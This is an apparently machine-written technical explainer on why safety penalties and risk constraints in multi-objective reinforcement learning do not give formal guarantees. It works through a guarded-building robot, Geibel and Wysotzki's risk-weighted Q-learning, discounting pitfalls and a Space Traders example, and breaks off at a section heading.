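# Safety requirements in the reward of multi-objective reinforcement learning, and why they carry no formal guarantee

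## Rewards, requirements and what a guarantee would have to say

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control a system, such as a robot or a chemical plant. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most such systems have requirements as well as goals. A chemical plant should yield a lot of product, but its pressure must also stay below the level at which the plant would explode. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses a separate reward for each of these concerns, which can include safety.

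A designer can put a safety requirement into the rewards by subtracting a penalty for every accident, by having the program learn the probability of an accident as a separate quantity, or by taking a weighted sum of several concerns. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) combined these ideas in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, first published in 2005. Their program learns the probability of an accident alongside the ordinary reward and adjusts the weight between the two to keep that probability below a limit the user chooses. They called the method a heuristic and had no general proof that the learning converges. A safety term in the reward does not by itself guarantee how the trained program will behave, although methods of this kind often do well in experiments.

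### A robot in a guarded building

Mason and colleagues, in *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, simulated a robot that collects flags from the rooms of a building and then goes to a goal area. Security cameras watch four of the doorways, and the mission ends if a camera detects the robot. Each of these doorways has three strips, one in the camera's direct view, one in partial view and one nearly hidden. Between Hall B and Room C, for example, the detection probabilities on the three strips are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The robot is expensive, so its owners require it to reach the goal with probability at least 0.75. They also want more than two flags, so a robot that only avoids risk would not meet their requirements.

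Suppose a smaller building has three rooms off one hall, with one flag in each room and a camera at each door. Each crossing on the hidden strip has a 0.05 chance of detection, so the robot enters and leaves a room undetected with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. No camera covers the route from the hall to the goal. Once the robot has found the hidden strips, it only has to decide how many rooms to visit.

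### Decision processes and Q-learning

Formally, such a building is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The state has to include everything that affects what happens next, here the robot's position and the flags it has collected. Given the state and the action, the probabilities don't depend on the earlier history, which is called the Markov property. Mason and colleagues' building has 14,976 states.

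A policy, written π, is a rule for which action to take in each state, possibly at random. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their total:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, while with γ = 1 all rewards count equally. Because of chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs, so the value function V^π(s) is defined as the expected return from state s under policy π. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the robot first takes action a in state s and then follows π. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state, and picking the action with the highest optimal Q-value in every state gives such a policy.

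The robot does not know T at the start, so it cannot calculate these numbers directly. Q-learning, the standard algorithm on which Geibel and Wysotzki also built, estimates them from experience. After each step it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. On the right, Q(s, a) is the old estimate, r is the reward that just arrived and s′ is the state the robot has landed in. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a fresh estimate of the same quantity, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. Take an old estimate of 2.0, a reward of 0 and a best next estimate of 3.0. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, which are Mason and colleagues' starting settings, the fresh estimate is 2.97 and the stored number rises from 2.0 to 2.097.

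The robot must sometimes try actions that currently look poor to learn about them. A common rule is to act at random with probability ε and take the best-looking action otherwise. If the robot visits every state infinitely often and α shrinks in a suitable way, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy. Real training runs stop after finitely many episodes (an episode is one mission from start to finish), and engineers hope the result is close enough to optimal.

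Even a perfectly learned value is an average over outcomes and does not show how likely each one is. Mason and colleagues gave their robot a reward of 1 for each flag and 1 for reaching the goal. Capture brought −1 and cancelled the flags collected so far. With the same rewards and no discounting in the three-room building, a robot that visits every room ends with 4 if it gets through and −1 if it is captured. It gets through with probability 0.9025³, or about 0.735, so the value of this policy is 4 × 0.735 − 0.265, or about 2.68. The owners care about the 0.735, but they cannot recover it from the 2.68 alone. Geibel and Wysotzki make the same complaint about large penalties for accidents, noting that the optimal policy will generally avoid accidents but that their probability is unknown.

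### Several rewards at once

The obvious remedy is to keep a separate reward for each objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a multi-objective decision process as an ordinary one except that its reward is a vector with one entry per objective. The value of a policy is then a vector too. The paper gives the example of a household robot that has smashed a vase. From a single value function, the owner can learn only that swerving would have lowered the value by, say, 3.451. Separate values could show that swerving would have cut the chance of breaking the vase to almost nothing but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then judge whether the robot got the probabilities wrong or its designer set the wrong priorities.

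Vectors do not always rank two policies. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and these policies form the Pareto front. In the three-room building, fetching one flag along the directly watched strip (survival probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225) is worse on every objective than fetching it along the hidden strip, so it is not on the front. Visiting two rooms neither dominates nor is dominated by visiting one, because the second room brings both more flags and more danger.

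To choose among Pareto-optimal policies, someone has to supply a preference. Scalarisation turns the vector into one number, and linear scalarisation does so with a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …. Linear scalarisation is attractive in practice because it converts the problem back into an ordinary decision process, to which ordinary algorithms apply (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024, *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*).

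A reward with a penalty for capture is still a weighted sum. Let F be the expected number of flags that reach the goal, G the probability of reaching it and c the size of the penalty. The value of a policy in the three-room building is F + (1 + c)G − c, so raising the penalty only raises the weight on G. The table gives the results for the four sensible policies and three penalties.

| Rooms visited | G, probability of reaching the goal | F, expected flags delivered | Value if c = 1 | Value if c = 7 | Value if c = 10 |
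|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.903 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 1.12 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.815 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 1.15 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.735 | 2.21 | 2.68 | 1.09 | 0.29 |

With a penalty of 1, the best policy visits all three rooms and fails the owners' requirement of at least 0.75. With a penalty of 7, it visits two rooms and meets the requirement. With a penalty of 10, it goes straight to the goal and fetches nothing. The best policy changes at penalties of about 6.26, 7.26 and 8.26. A designer can't get these figures from the phrase "at least 0.75" alone, and has to find them by solving the problem or by trying penalties until the behaviour looks right, which Hayes and colleagues describe as a "semi-blind manual process".

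### Requirements as constraints

A requirement of this sort is more naturally a limit than a weight. A constrained decision process, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it, adds to the ordinary reward r one or more cost functions c⁽ⁱ⁾, each with a limit dᵢ. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π and Jᵢ(π) for its expected total of cost i, both discounted by γ. The problem is to

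maximise J(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i.

A policy is feasible if it respects all the limits. In the three-room building, a single undiscounted cost of 1 for capture, with a limit of 0.25, is enough. Visiting no rooms, one room or two rooms is feasible, and visiting two is the best of these.

A policy that sometimes chooses at random can do better still. Suppose that when the robot returns to the hall with two flags, it tries the third room with probability 0.81. It then reaches the goal with probability almost exactly 0.75, and its value under the original rewards rises from 2.26 to about 2.60. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore define the optimum over policies that may randomise.

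Many algorithms turn the constraint back into a penalty by maximising r − λc, where the Lagrange multiplier λ rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when there is slack. This automates the search for a penalty weight, but the learner still has to judge from estimates whether the policy breaks the limit.

What exactly the limit restricts also needs care. Geibel and Wysotzki start from error states, which are states the system must not enter and in which an episode ends. The risk of a policy π from state x is the probability that the system ever enters one:

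ρ^π(x) = P(xᵢ is an error state for some i, given x₀ = x).

The user's risk limit, ω, is the largest acceptable risk. In the building, the error state is capture and ω is 0.25. A cost of 1 on capture occurs at most once per episode, so its expected total equals the risk. That equality fails in two common situations. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out the variants. If the system can pass through unsafe states and carry on, the expected number of unsafe steps is at least as large as the probability of ever being unsafe, so a limit on the expected number is stricter than the same limit on the probability. Discounting makes the limit looser. With γ = 0.99, a capture at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the total cost. If every capture came that late, a limit of 0.25 on the discounted cost would allow a true risk of about 0.68.

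### Writing the requirement down

For a proof, the requirement has to be a precise statement, and probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a notation for such statements. Mason and colleagues give the example

P≥0.95[¬RoomA U goal]

Here RoomA and goal are labels on states, ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The formula means "with probability at least 0.95, the robot stays out of Room A until it reaches the goal". A run counts towards this probability only if the robot reaches the goal, so a robot that waits in the hall forever fails the requirement even though it never enters Room A. It would satisfy the requirement if U were replaced with the weak until, written W.

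The letter F stands for "eventually". The owners' requirement is P≥0.75[F goal], and "the risk is at most ω" becomes

P≤ω[F error]

where the label error marks the error states. These two are close relatives but not the same. If the robot reaches the goal with probability at least 0.75, and the mission ends there, its risk is at most 0.25. The reverse does not follow, since the robot waiting in the hall has a risk of zero and no flags to show for it. A formula can also carry a deadline: F≤20 goal means that the robot gets to the goal within 20 steps.

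Whether a formula is true also depends on whether the model includes a policy. PRISM is a model checker, a program that computes from a mathematical model whether such a property holds. According to *The P operator*, a page of PRISM's manual, a bound checked on a decision process with no policy attached has to hold for every possible policy. P≤0.25[F error] is therefore false for the three-room building, because a robot that walks in and out of a watched door for ever is sure to end up on camera. Under one particular policy the process is purely random, and each state has a single probability of reaching an error, as PRISM's *Adversaries* explains. For the two-room policy that probability is about 0.185, so the formula is true. The query P=?[F error] returns the probability itself, whereas a formula with a bound returns only true or false.

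### Four claims about a safe policy

Someone who calls a learned controller safe may have any of four claims in mind.

- The objective rewards safety.
- The best policy for the objective is safe.
- The learned policy passed its tests.
- There is a proof that the learned policy is safe.

The reward function shows whether the objective rewards safety. Mason and colleagues' objective does, because it gives −1 for capture, but that penalty doesn't establish what the robot will do.

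Whether the best policy is safe depends on numbers such as the penalty. In the three-room building, the best policy is unsafe with a penalty of 1 but safe with a penalty of 7. Training may also never find the best policy. Mason and colleagues trained an ordinary reward learner for 20 million episodes, and it reached the goal with probability 0.72, short of the required 0.75. Another robot, which they trained with some routes forbidden, reached the goal with probability 0.78 and earned an expected reward of 4.5, against 4.01 for the ordinary learner. The ordinary learner had therefore not found the best policy, and runs of more than a billion episodes did no better. Its failure does not show whether the best policy for that reward would have met the requirement.

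Tests measure the learned policy directly. Mason and colleagues found the 0.72 by running each final policy 10,000 times. Such tests can support a statistical guarantee, meaning a bound on the risk that holds with a stated confidence. If a robot completes 10,000 independent runs without a capture, its risk per run is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence, as long as the runs resemble the conditions it will meet later. More runs without a capture would lower that bound but never bring it to zero, and verifying a requirement of at most one failure in a million with the same confidence would take about three million of them.

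A formal guarantee is a proof, under stated assumptions, that a particular policy has a particular property. It has no sampling error, but it is only as good as its assumptions. Mason and colleagues used PRISM on a simplified model of their building, with 448 states instead of 14,976, in which a policy fixes only the order of rooms and halls. Of 10,000 such plans drawn at random, 14 satisfied both of the owners' requirements. Mason and colleagues assumed that the robot would learn to cross each doorway on the hidden strip, and they state that a robot that has not learned well enough may break the requirement. In the three-room building, a plan with two rooms has a 0.815 probability of reaching the goal if the robot uses the hidden strips. If it has settled on the partly visible strips instead, the probability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, and the plan fails the requirement despite its proof. The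 evidence for each trained robot was again 10,000 simulated runs.

Some guarantees are also established before training, by a theorem that any policy an algorithm returns will have a given property if certain conditions hold. The convergence of Q-learning is a theorem of this type, but it concerns optimality rather than safety, and it requires infinitely many visits to every state, which no actual run achieves. Other guarantees come from checking the finished policy. A check does not depend on how the training went and can provide a guarantee even when the algorithm has no theory behind it, but it must be repeated whenever the policy changes.

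All of this concerns the policy at the end of training. Kushwaha and colleagues define the aim of safe reinforcement learning as meeting the constraints during training and in deployment, and Wachi and colleagues describe work on planetary exploration and medical treatment in which a limit must hold at every step, even while the system is still learning. Both requirements are much harder to meet. Mason and colleagues' ordinary learner began by acting at random 80% of the time. If only one in ten of its 20 million training episodes had ended in capture, training with real robots rather than in a simulator would have lost two million of them. Geibel and Wysotzki's limit ω also applies to the final policy, and their program learns how dangerous an action is from episodes that end in error states.

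## Geibel and Wysotzki's method: risk as a second value function

Geibel and Wysotzki object that a large negative reward for entering an error state leaves the probability of an error unknown and gives the user no way to specify an acceptable risk, such as 1%. They also thought it inappropriate to weigh the cost of an explosion against a chemical plant's yield when human lives are at stake. Taleghan and Dietterich (2018), in *Efficient Exploration for Constrained MDPs*, add that a large penalty does not show whether any policy would keep the risk within bounds. They work on invasive species, where the catastrophe is the extinction of a native species.

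Most earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning dealt with the variance of the return or its worst outcomes, neither of which helps much here. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible need not have a higher variance than one that heads for the goal as fast as possible. They wanted the highest-value policy whose risk stays within ω, rather than the policy with the lowest risk.

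### Where the idea came from

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, had already worked out how to learn from rewards that are vectors. Their example is a donkey between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, the food on the other may be stolen, and if it never moves, it starves. The donkey has one reward for eating and another for stolen plates. They capped the value of eating at the amount the donkey needs to survive, so that all policies that feed it enough score the same on eating. They then ranked those policies by the number of plates stolen. In this way, a fixed order of priority between two values can express a constraint.

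The cut-off makes the calculation approximate and can lose the best solutions. It also requires rewards that are never negative, so Geibel and Wysotzki could not use it. A note in the 2004 revision of the donkey paper thanks Geibel for finding a problem in how the original version turned a constrained problem into an unconstrained one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) combines an ordering of this kind with a weighted sum. It already includes the risk limit ω and a heuristic that adjusts the weight between value and risk. The 2005 paper extends the method to systems with continuous states, such as a feed tank in a chemical plant, by using neural networks instead of tables of values.

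### Risk as an expected total

Q-learning can estimate the expected total of any number received step by step. The central result of the 2005 paper is a way to express a probability as an expected total of this kind.

An episode ends either in an error state or in a harmless final state such as the goal. Geibel and Wysotzki add a state, η, which the system enters after either ending and where nothing more happens. They also define a cost signal r̄, separate from the reward r, that is 1 on the step from an error state to η and 0 on every other step.

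Take any policy π and add up this cost over one episode, without discounting:

R̄ = r̄₀ + r̄₁ + r̄₂ + …

If the episode reaches an error state, the system leaves that state for η exactly once, so R̄ = 1. If it never reaches one, every term is 0 and so is R̄. A quantity that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has the expected value 1 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = q, and here q is the probability of entering an error state. Therefore

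ρ^π(s) = E[r̄₀ + r̄₁ + r̄₂ + … | s₀ = s].

The agent incurs the cost when it leaves the error state, so the formula also holds for an episode that starts there. Such an episode has a risk of 1 by definition, but the agent would never incur a cost on entry because it is already in the error state.

Because the risk is an expected total, it satisfies the same kind of step-by-step equation as an ordinary value function. Outside the error states, the risk of a state is the average risk of the possible next states. In the three-room building, a robot with one room left to visit must make two more crossings, and its risk is 1 − 0.9025 = 0.0975. With two rooms left, the cameras catch it at the first room with probability 0.0975, and otherwise it is back in the hall with one room left. Its risk is therefore 0.0975 + 0.9025 × 0.0975, or about 0.185, which agrees with the direct calculation.

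The requirement "risk at most ω" therefore enters the problem exactly, and nobody has to guess how heavily to weigh an accident. This depends on the episode ending at the first error. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who train humanoid robots and drones, avoid that condition in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* by scoring the whole trajectory at once, with 1 if the system stayed safe throughout and 0 otherwise. R̄ is 1 minus that score. Geibel and Wysotzki get the same 0-or-1 value for R̄ by stopping the episode at the first violation. In the feed tank, they impose this stop artificially, since the process could otherwise continue.

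The full problem is to maximise the average value over the possible starting states while keeping ρ^π(s) ≤ ω for every state the user cares about. The user may care about a single starting state or about all the non-error states. In the second case there may be no feasible policy, because the risk from some states may exceed ω under every policy.

Geibel and Wysotzki also restrict the search to policies that are deterministic and do not change over time, for efficiency and so that the system behaves predictably. Taleghan and Dietterich make the same choice because randomised policies confuse the people who have to approve them. The restriction rules out the policy in which the robot sometimes tries the third room, even though it did better than any deterministic policy that stays within the limit.

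### The learning algorithm

The program keeps two tables. Q(s, a) estimates the expected return after action a in state s, and Q̄(s, a) estimates the probability that an error will follow. From these it computes a combined score,

Q_ξ(s, a) = ξQ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a),

where ξ ≥ 0 is the value weight. At ξ = 0 only the risk counts, and as ξ grows the ordinary value comes to dominate.

Suppose the program takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and the cost r̄, and lands in s′. It first picks the greedy action a* in s′, which is the action with the highest combined score. If two actions tie, it prefers the one with the higher Q. It then updates both tables:

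Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a*)]

Q̄(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q̄(s, a) + α[r̄ + γ̄Q̄(s′, a*)]

Here γ̄ is the discount factor for the risk, which must be 1 for Q̄ to be a true probability. Both updates use the same action a*. If each table used its own best action instead, Q would estimate the value of a reckless policy and Q̄ the risk of a cautious one, and the combined score would not describe any single policy.

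Suppose the stored numbers for crossing a doorway are Q = 2.0 and Q̄ = 0.12, with ξ = 0.15, α = 0.1 and no discounting, and a camera catches the robot as it crosses. The error state has a Q of 0 and, once the program has learned it, a Q̄ of 1. The update lowers Q to 1.8 and raises Q̄ to 0.208, so the combined score falls from 0.18 to 0.062. After a safe crossing, Q̄ would instead move towards the risk of the next state.

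If the tables start at zero, Q̄ can rise only after the program has been in an error state. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) objects to the method because the program must crash the car or the helicopter repeatedly before it can estimate the risk of a crash. In a simulator, these crashes only use up computing time.

To choose ξ, the program starts at 0 and learns a policy with approximately the lowest possible risk. If even that policy's risk exceeds ω, the limit is probably out of reach. Otherwise the program raises ξ slightly and learns again, starting from the old tables. At each new ξ, it resets the learning rate to 1 and then lets it decline. Once the greedy policy is stable enough, the program checks its risk. It repeats these steps until the risk of one of the protected states exceeds ω, then keeps the last policy that stayed within the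 limit.

Suppose the robot in the three-room building gets a reward of 1 for each flag it delivers and 1 for reaching the goal. Capture needs no penalty in r, because Q̄ accounts for it. Suppose also that ω is 0.25 and that the mission has a generous time limit, so every run ends. If the program learned all the values perfectly, it would find the following.

| ξ | Best policy for the combined score | Risk | Value |
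|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no rooms | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | no rooms | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.13 | one room | 0.098 | 1.81 |
| 0.15 | two rooms | 0.185 | 2.44 |
| 0.16 | three rooms | 0.265 | 2.94 |

At ξ = 0.16 the risk exceeds 0.25, so the program goes back to the policy with two rooms, which is the best deterministic policy within the limit. The tie-break matters in the first row, where ξ = 0. A robot that waits in the hall until time runs out has the same zero risk as one that goes to the goal, so only the comparison of Q makes the robot go to the goal.

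The step size also matters. With steps of 0.1, the program would go from no rooms at 0.10 straight to three rooms at 0.20, then fall back on fetching nothing, although two better policies lie in between.

Learned values also fluctuate. In the feed-tank experiments, the largest weight ξ with an estimated risk below ω did not always have the highest estimated value. Geibel and Wysotzki did better by choosing the weight with the highest estimated value among all those with an estimated risk below ω.

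### The penalty inside the weight

When the reward and the risk have the same discount factor, the combined score can be rewritten. For ξ > 0 and a common factor γ, the score of a policy is

E[Σ γⁱ(ξrᵢ − r̄ᵢ)] = ξ E[Σ γⁱ(rᵢ − r̄ᵢ/ξ)].

The factor ξ in front does not change which policy is best. For any fixed ξ, the program therefore maximizes the original reward with a penalty of 1/ξ for an error, which is the approach Geibel and Wysotzki had set aside. In the building example, ξ = 0.15 corresponds to a penalty of 6.67, which lies in the range from 6.26 to 7.26 where two rooms are best.

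In their grid world, a small test problem, the search stopped at ξ = 0.64, which corresponds to a penalty of about −1.56. This figure is only approximate because that run discounted the reward but not the risk. The penalty applies one step after the system enters the error state, so when γ is below 1, a designer who applies it on entry should use the slightly smaller penalty −γ/ξ, which is about −1.41 at γ = 0.9.

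The method therefore improves on a plain penalty by adding a second table, Q̄, which estimates the risk separately and which the program uses to decide when to stop. The quantity 1/ξ acts as the Lagrange multiplier λ. It starts out infinite and only decreases, so the search approaches the risk limit from the safe side. As with other weighted sums, the method can only find policies that are best for some value of ξ.

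### When the learning converges

Geibel and Wysotzki's convergence claims apply to learning with a fixed ξ in a problem with finitely many states, and they depend on the two discount factors.

| Discount factors | Status of the claim |
|---|---|
| γ = γ̄ = 1 | Convergence to an optimal policy for the weighted problem follows from known theorems, if episodes end |
| γ = γ̄ < 1 | The same, without the condition on episodes, but Q̄ now understates the risk |
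| γ < γ̄, no state can recur in an episode | Geibel and Wysotzki conjecture convergence, possibly to a suboptimal policy |
| γ < γ̄, states can recur | No guarantee, and the policy may oscillate |

When the discount factors are equal, the combined score is an ordinary value function for the reward ξr − r̄, and the theorems about Q-learning apply. A policy is proper if it is certain to reach an end state. Without discounting, the theorems require either that all policies are proper, or that at least one is and the others accumulate an infinite penalty. The three-room building meets neither condition without its time limit, because a robot can wait in the hall forever without penalty. The feed tank runs for a fixed number of steps, so all its policies are proper.

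Unequal discount factors cause trouble because the balance between reward and risk changes over time. Suppose γ = 0.9 and γ̄ = 1. At the start of the episode, a reward 20 steps away has lost 88% of its weight, while an error at that point counts in full. The best plan may therefore take a chance in some state early on and avoid the same chance if it returns to that state later. A table with one entry for each state and action cannot represent such a plan. The program also calculates the trade-off at each state as if the episode had just begun, so the choice that looks best there can spoil the plan made at an earlier state. If the choice at the earlier state then changes, so does what follows. Taleghan and Dietterich note that finding the best policy that is deterministic and does not change over time is NP-complete in this case, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

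Geibel and Wysotzki saw oscillations in preliminary experiments. The program tended to move between sensible policies without getting very bad in between, but they left open whether it converges and how useful the resulting policies are. In the grid world, which has unequal factors and recurring states, the program still settled on a feasible policy. They attributed this to the learning rate, which shrinks towards zero. A shrinking learning rate will make the values in almost any table stop changing, so the fact that a policy has stopped changing is weak evidence that it is the best one.

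None of these results covers the search over ξ, which is a heuristic, and none covers the neural networks in the feed-tank controller.

### Discounted risk

To prevent oscillation, Geibel and Wysotzki suggest discounting the risk by the same factor as the reward:

ρ^π_γ(s) = E[r̄₀ + γr̄₁ + γ²r̄₂ + … | s₀ = s].

An error state that the system enters at step k now contributes γᵏ instead of 1, so the discounted risk is never larger than the true risk and can be much smaller. For example, if γ = 0.9, a policy that is certain to enter an error state at step 20 has a true risk of 1 but a discounted risk of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, which satisfies the grid world's limit of 0.13.

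Discounting also rewards delay. A robot that waits ten steps before taking the same chance is no safer, but its discounted risk falls to 35% of its original value. In a small grid of their own, Taleghan and Dietterich found that the policy with the lowest discounted risk moved towards the goal more slowly than the policy with the lowest true risk.

As a partial remedy, Geibel and Wysotzki propose that the program learn with the discounted risk but use the true risk to decide when to stop raising ξ. This requires a second risk estimate for each state. The remedy can keep the policy that blows up at step 20 from passing the check, but the candidate policies still come from an objective that gives late errors little weight.

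The discounted risk is exactly the probability that an error occurs before the episode stops, if the episode has a 1 − γ chance of stopping after every step, whatever the system is doing. This is because the chance that such an episode is still running at step k is γᵏ. Geibel and Wysotzki mention this interpretation, and Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, prove the matching result for the probability of staying safe. At γ = 0.9, an episode that stops this way lasts about ten steps on average. If the system actually runs for hundreds of steps, the discounted risk therefore gives the probability of an error over a much shorter run.

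Li and colleagues also explain why designers accept this distortion. Without discounting, the equations for safety are generally not contractions, meaning that repeated updates may not bring two different guesses closer together. For the waiting robot, the risk equation is ρ(hall) = ρ(hall), which every number satisfies, so updates would never correct a wrong initial guess. With discounting, the equation becomes ρ(hall) = 0.9ρ(hall), whose only solution is 0.

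Discounting lowers the estimated probability of an event, which errs on the safe side for a goal but not for an error state. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state. Discounting multiplies the estimate by γᵀ when the goal is T steps away, which makes it a lower bound on the chance of success. A controller that passes a threshold on the lower bound also passes it on the true probability. But a good controller could fail, because with γ = 0.99 a goal that the robot is certain to reach after 200 steps scores only 0.13. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by an estimate of the average shrinkage on successful runs. For an error state, the user needs an upper bound on the risk, but discounting gives a lower bound.

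### An estimate afterwards

Geibel and Wysotzki write in their conclusion that the neural-network version of their method, unlike an exact method, has no performance guarantee in advance, although one can estimate the learned policy's performance afterwards. The learned network may not be optimal, learning may diverge, and training takes a long time. Taleghan and Dietterich also note that the method has no performance guarantee, and they designed an algorithm whose answers have a statistical guarantee.

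The tabular version has a similar gap, even where the convergence theorems apply, because the program must compare Q̄ with ω after a finite amount of learning. In the three-room building, the policy with three rooms has a true risk of 0.265, and the program accepts this infeasible policy if it underestimates the risk by 0.015. The search makes such mistakes more likely than a single comparison would, because it checks a series of policies and moves to a riskier one each time the estimate is low enough.

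An estimate from fresh test runs avoids the errors in the table, but it has its own sampling error. Geibel and Wysotzki used 1,000 test runs for each learned tank controller. With 1,000 runs of the three-room policy, the standard error of the measured risk is about 0.014, and roughly one test in seven would measure a risk of 0.25 or less. More runs would settle whether this policy's risk is above 0.25.

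### Other kinds of constraint

Geibel's 2006 paper *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* extended the weighted method beyond error states. In one example, a robot collects items on a limited battery. Its owner might limit either its average energy use or the probability that a single mission uses more energy than the battery holds.

Geibel gives the program the weighted reward ξr + (1 − ξ)c, where ξ now lies between 0 and 1. The second reward, c, is negative when it represents a cost. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so a value weight of 0.64 in the old form corresponds to about 0.39 in the new one. Both rewards have the same discount factor, because problems with unequal factors are relatively rare in applications and very hard to solve.

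This formula can directly express a limit on average energy use, but not a limit on the probability of running out. Energy use adds up over many steps, so its expected total is not a probability, and the exact encoding used for error states no longer works. Markov's inequality gives a safe but strict alternative. If a battery holds 100 units and average use is at most 5, the probability of using 100 or more is at most 5%, but a robot that may use only a twentieth of its battery on average will not collect much. Geibel instead varies ξ, estimates the probability of a violation from test runs, and keeps the best policy whose estimate is within the limit.

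Another approach is to include the energy used so far in the state. Running out of energy then becomes an event that the program can detect and penalise, much like entering an error state. The number of states grows with the number of energy levels and, if there is discounting, also with the length of the episode.

Geibel compared these approaches on 20 randomly generated problems with between 2 and 50 states. The benchmark was linear programming, a standard optimisation technique that needs a complete model of the system and can return randomised policies. The weighted method did about as well, which Geibel called very surprising because it can find only deterministic policies. However, the policies from linear programming were rarely randomised on these problems. Adding the energy level to the state gave the worst results, because it increased the number of states and required rounding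 energy into levels. Random problems may make the weighted method look better than it is, and Geibel notes that one can construct problems by hand on which linear programming does better.

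## Theorems on what a weighted reward can select

Even if training always finds the best policy for the designer's reward, that policy must still meet the requirement. In the three-room building, the designer can ensure this by choosing a penalty that makes the policy with two rooms the best one. In other problems, some with only two decisions, no weight makes the policy the user wants the best one.

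### Space Traders

Space Traders, which Ding and colleagues use as a benchmark, is a problem of this kind. A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns to A with the payment. On each leg it can take an indirect route, take a direct route or teleport. A failure on either leg ends the mission.

| Leg | Action | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
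| A to B | Indirect | 1.00 | 12 | – | 12 |
| A to B | Direct | 0.90 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| A to B | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | Indirect | 1.00 | 10 | – | 10 |
| B to A | Direct | 0.90 | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| B to A | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ship receives a reward of 1 for getting home and a second reward equal to the negative of the time it takes. The user wants the fastest policy that gets home with probability at least 0.88, so the risk limit ω is 0.12.

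A deterministic policy chooses one action for each leg, so there are nine such policies. DI, for example, goes direct from A and indirect from B. It succeeds with probability 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and its mean time is 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5, since only 90% of ships reach the second leg. The last three columns of the table give the weighted sum, with weight w on success and weight 1 on time saved.

| Policy | Success | Mean time | At least 0.88? | Score at w = 60 | Score at w = 80 | Score at w = 100 |
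|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1.0000 | 22.00 | yes | 38.0 | 58.0 | 78.0 |
| ID | 0.9000 | 19.90 | yes | 34.1 | 52.1 | 70.1 |
| DI | 0.9000 | 14.50 | yes | 39.5 | 57.5 | 75.5 |
| TI | 0.8500 | 8.50 | no | 42.5 | 59.5 | 76.5 |
| IT | 0.8500 | 12.00 | no | 39.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| DD | 0.8100 | 12.61 | no | 36.0 | 52.2 | 68.4 |
| DT | 0.7650 | 5.50 | no | 40.4 | 55.7 | 71.0 |
| TD | 0.7650 | 6.72 | no | 39.2 | 54.5 | 69.8 |
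| TT | 0.7225 | 0.00 | no | 43.4 | 57.8 | 72.3 |

Three policies meet the requirement, and DI is the fastest of them. But DI does not have the highest score in any of the three columns, and it would not at any other weight. TT and TI tie when 0.7225w = 0.85w − 8.5, at w ≈ 66.7. TI and II tie when 0.85w − 8.5 = w − 22, at w = 90. The best policy is therefore TT below 66.7, TI between 66.7 and 90, and II above 90. DI beats II only if w is below 75, and it beats TI only if w is above 120, so it can never beat both. It comes closest at w = 90, where it trails both by 1.5 points.

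Geibel and Wysotzki's search has the same problem. A value weight of ξ corresponds to w = 1/ξ. The search starts at ξ = 0 and keeps the least risky policy, II, until ξ reaches 1/90 (about 0.011), where it switches to TI. TI's risk of 0.15 exceeds the limit of 0.12, so the search returns to II. Neither smaller steps in ξ nor better estimates would help. The convergence theorems for a fixed ξ apply in full, because neither signal is discounted and every mission ends after at most two legs. The ship is safe but takes 22 units of time, when 14.5 would have been enough.

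### Dents in the Pareto front

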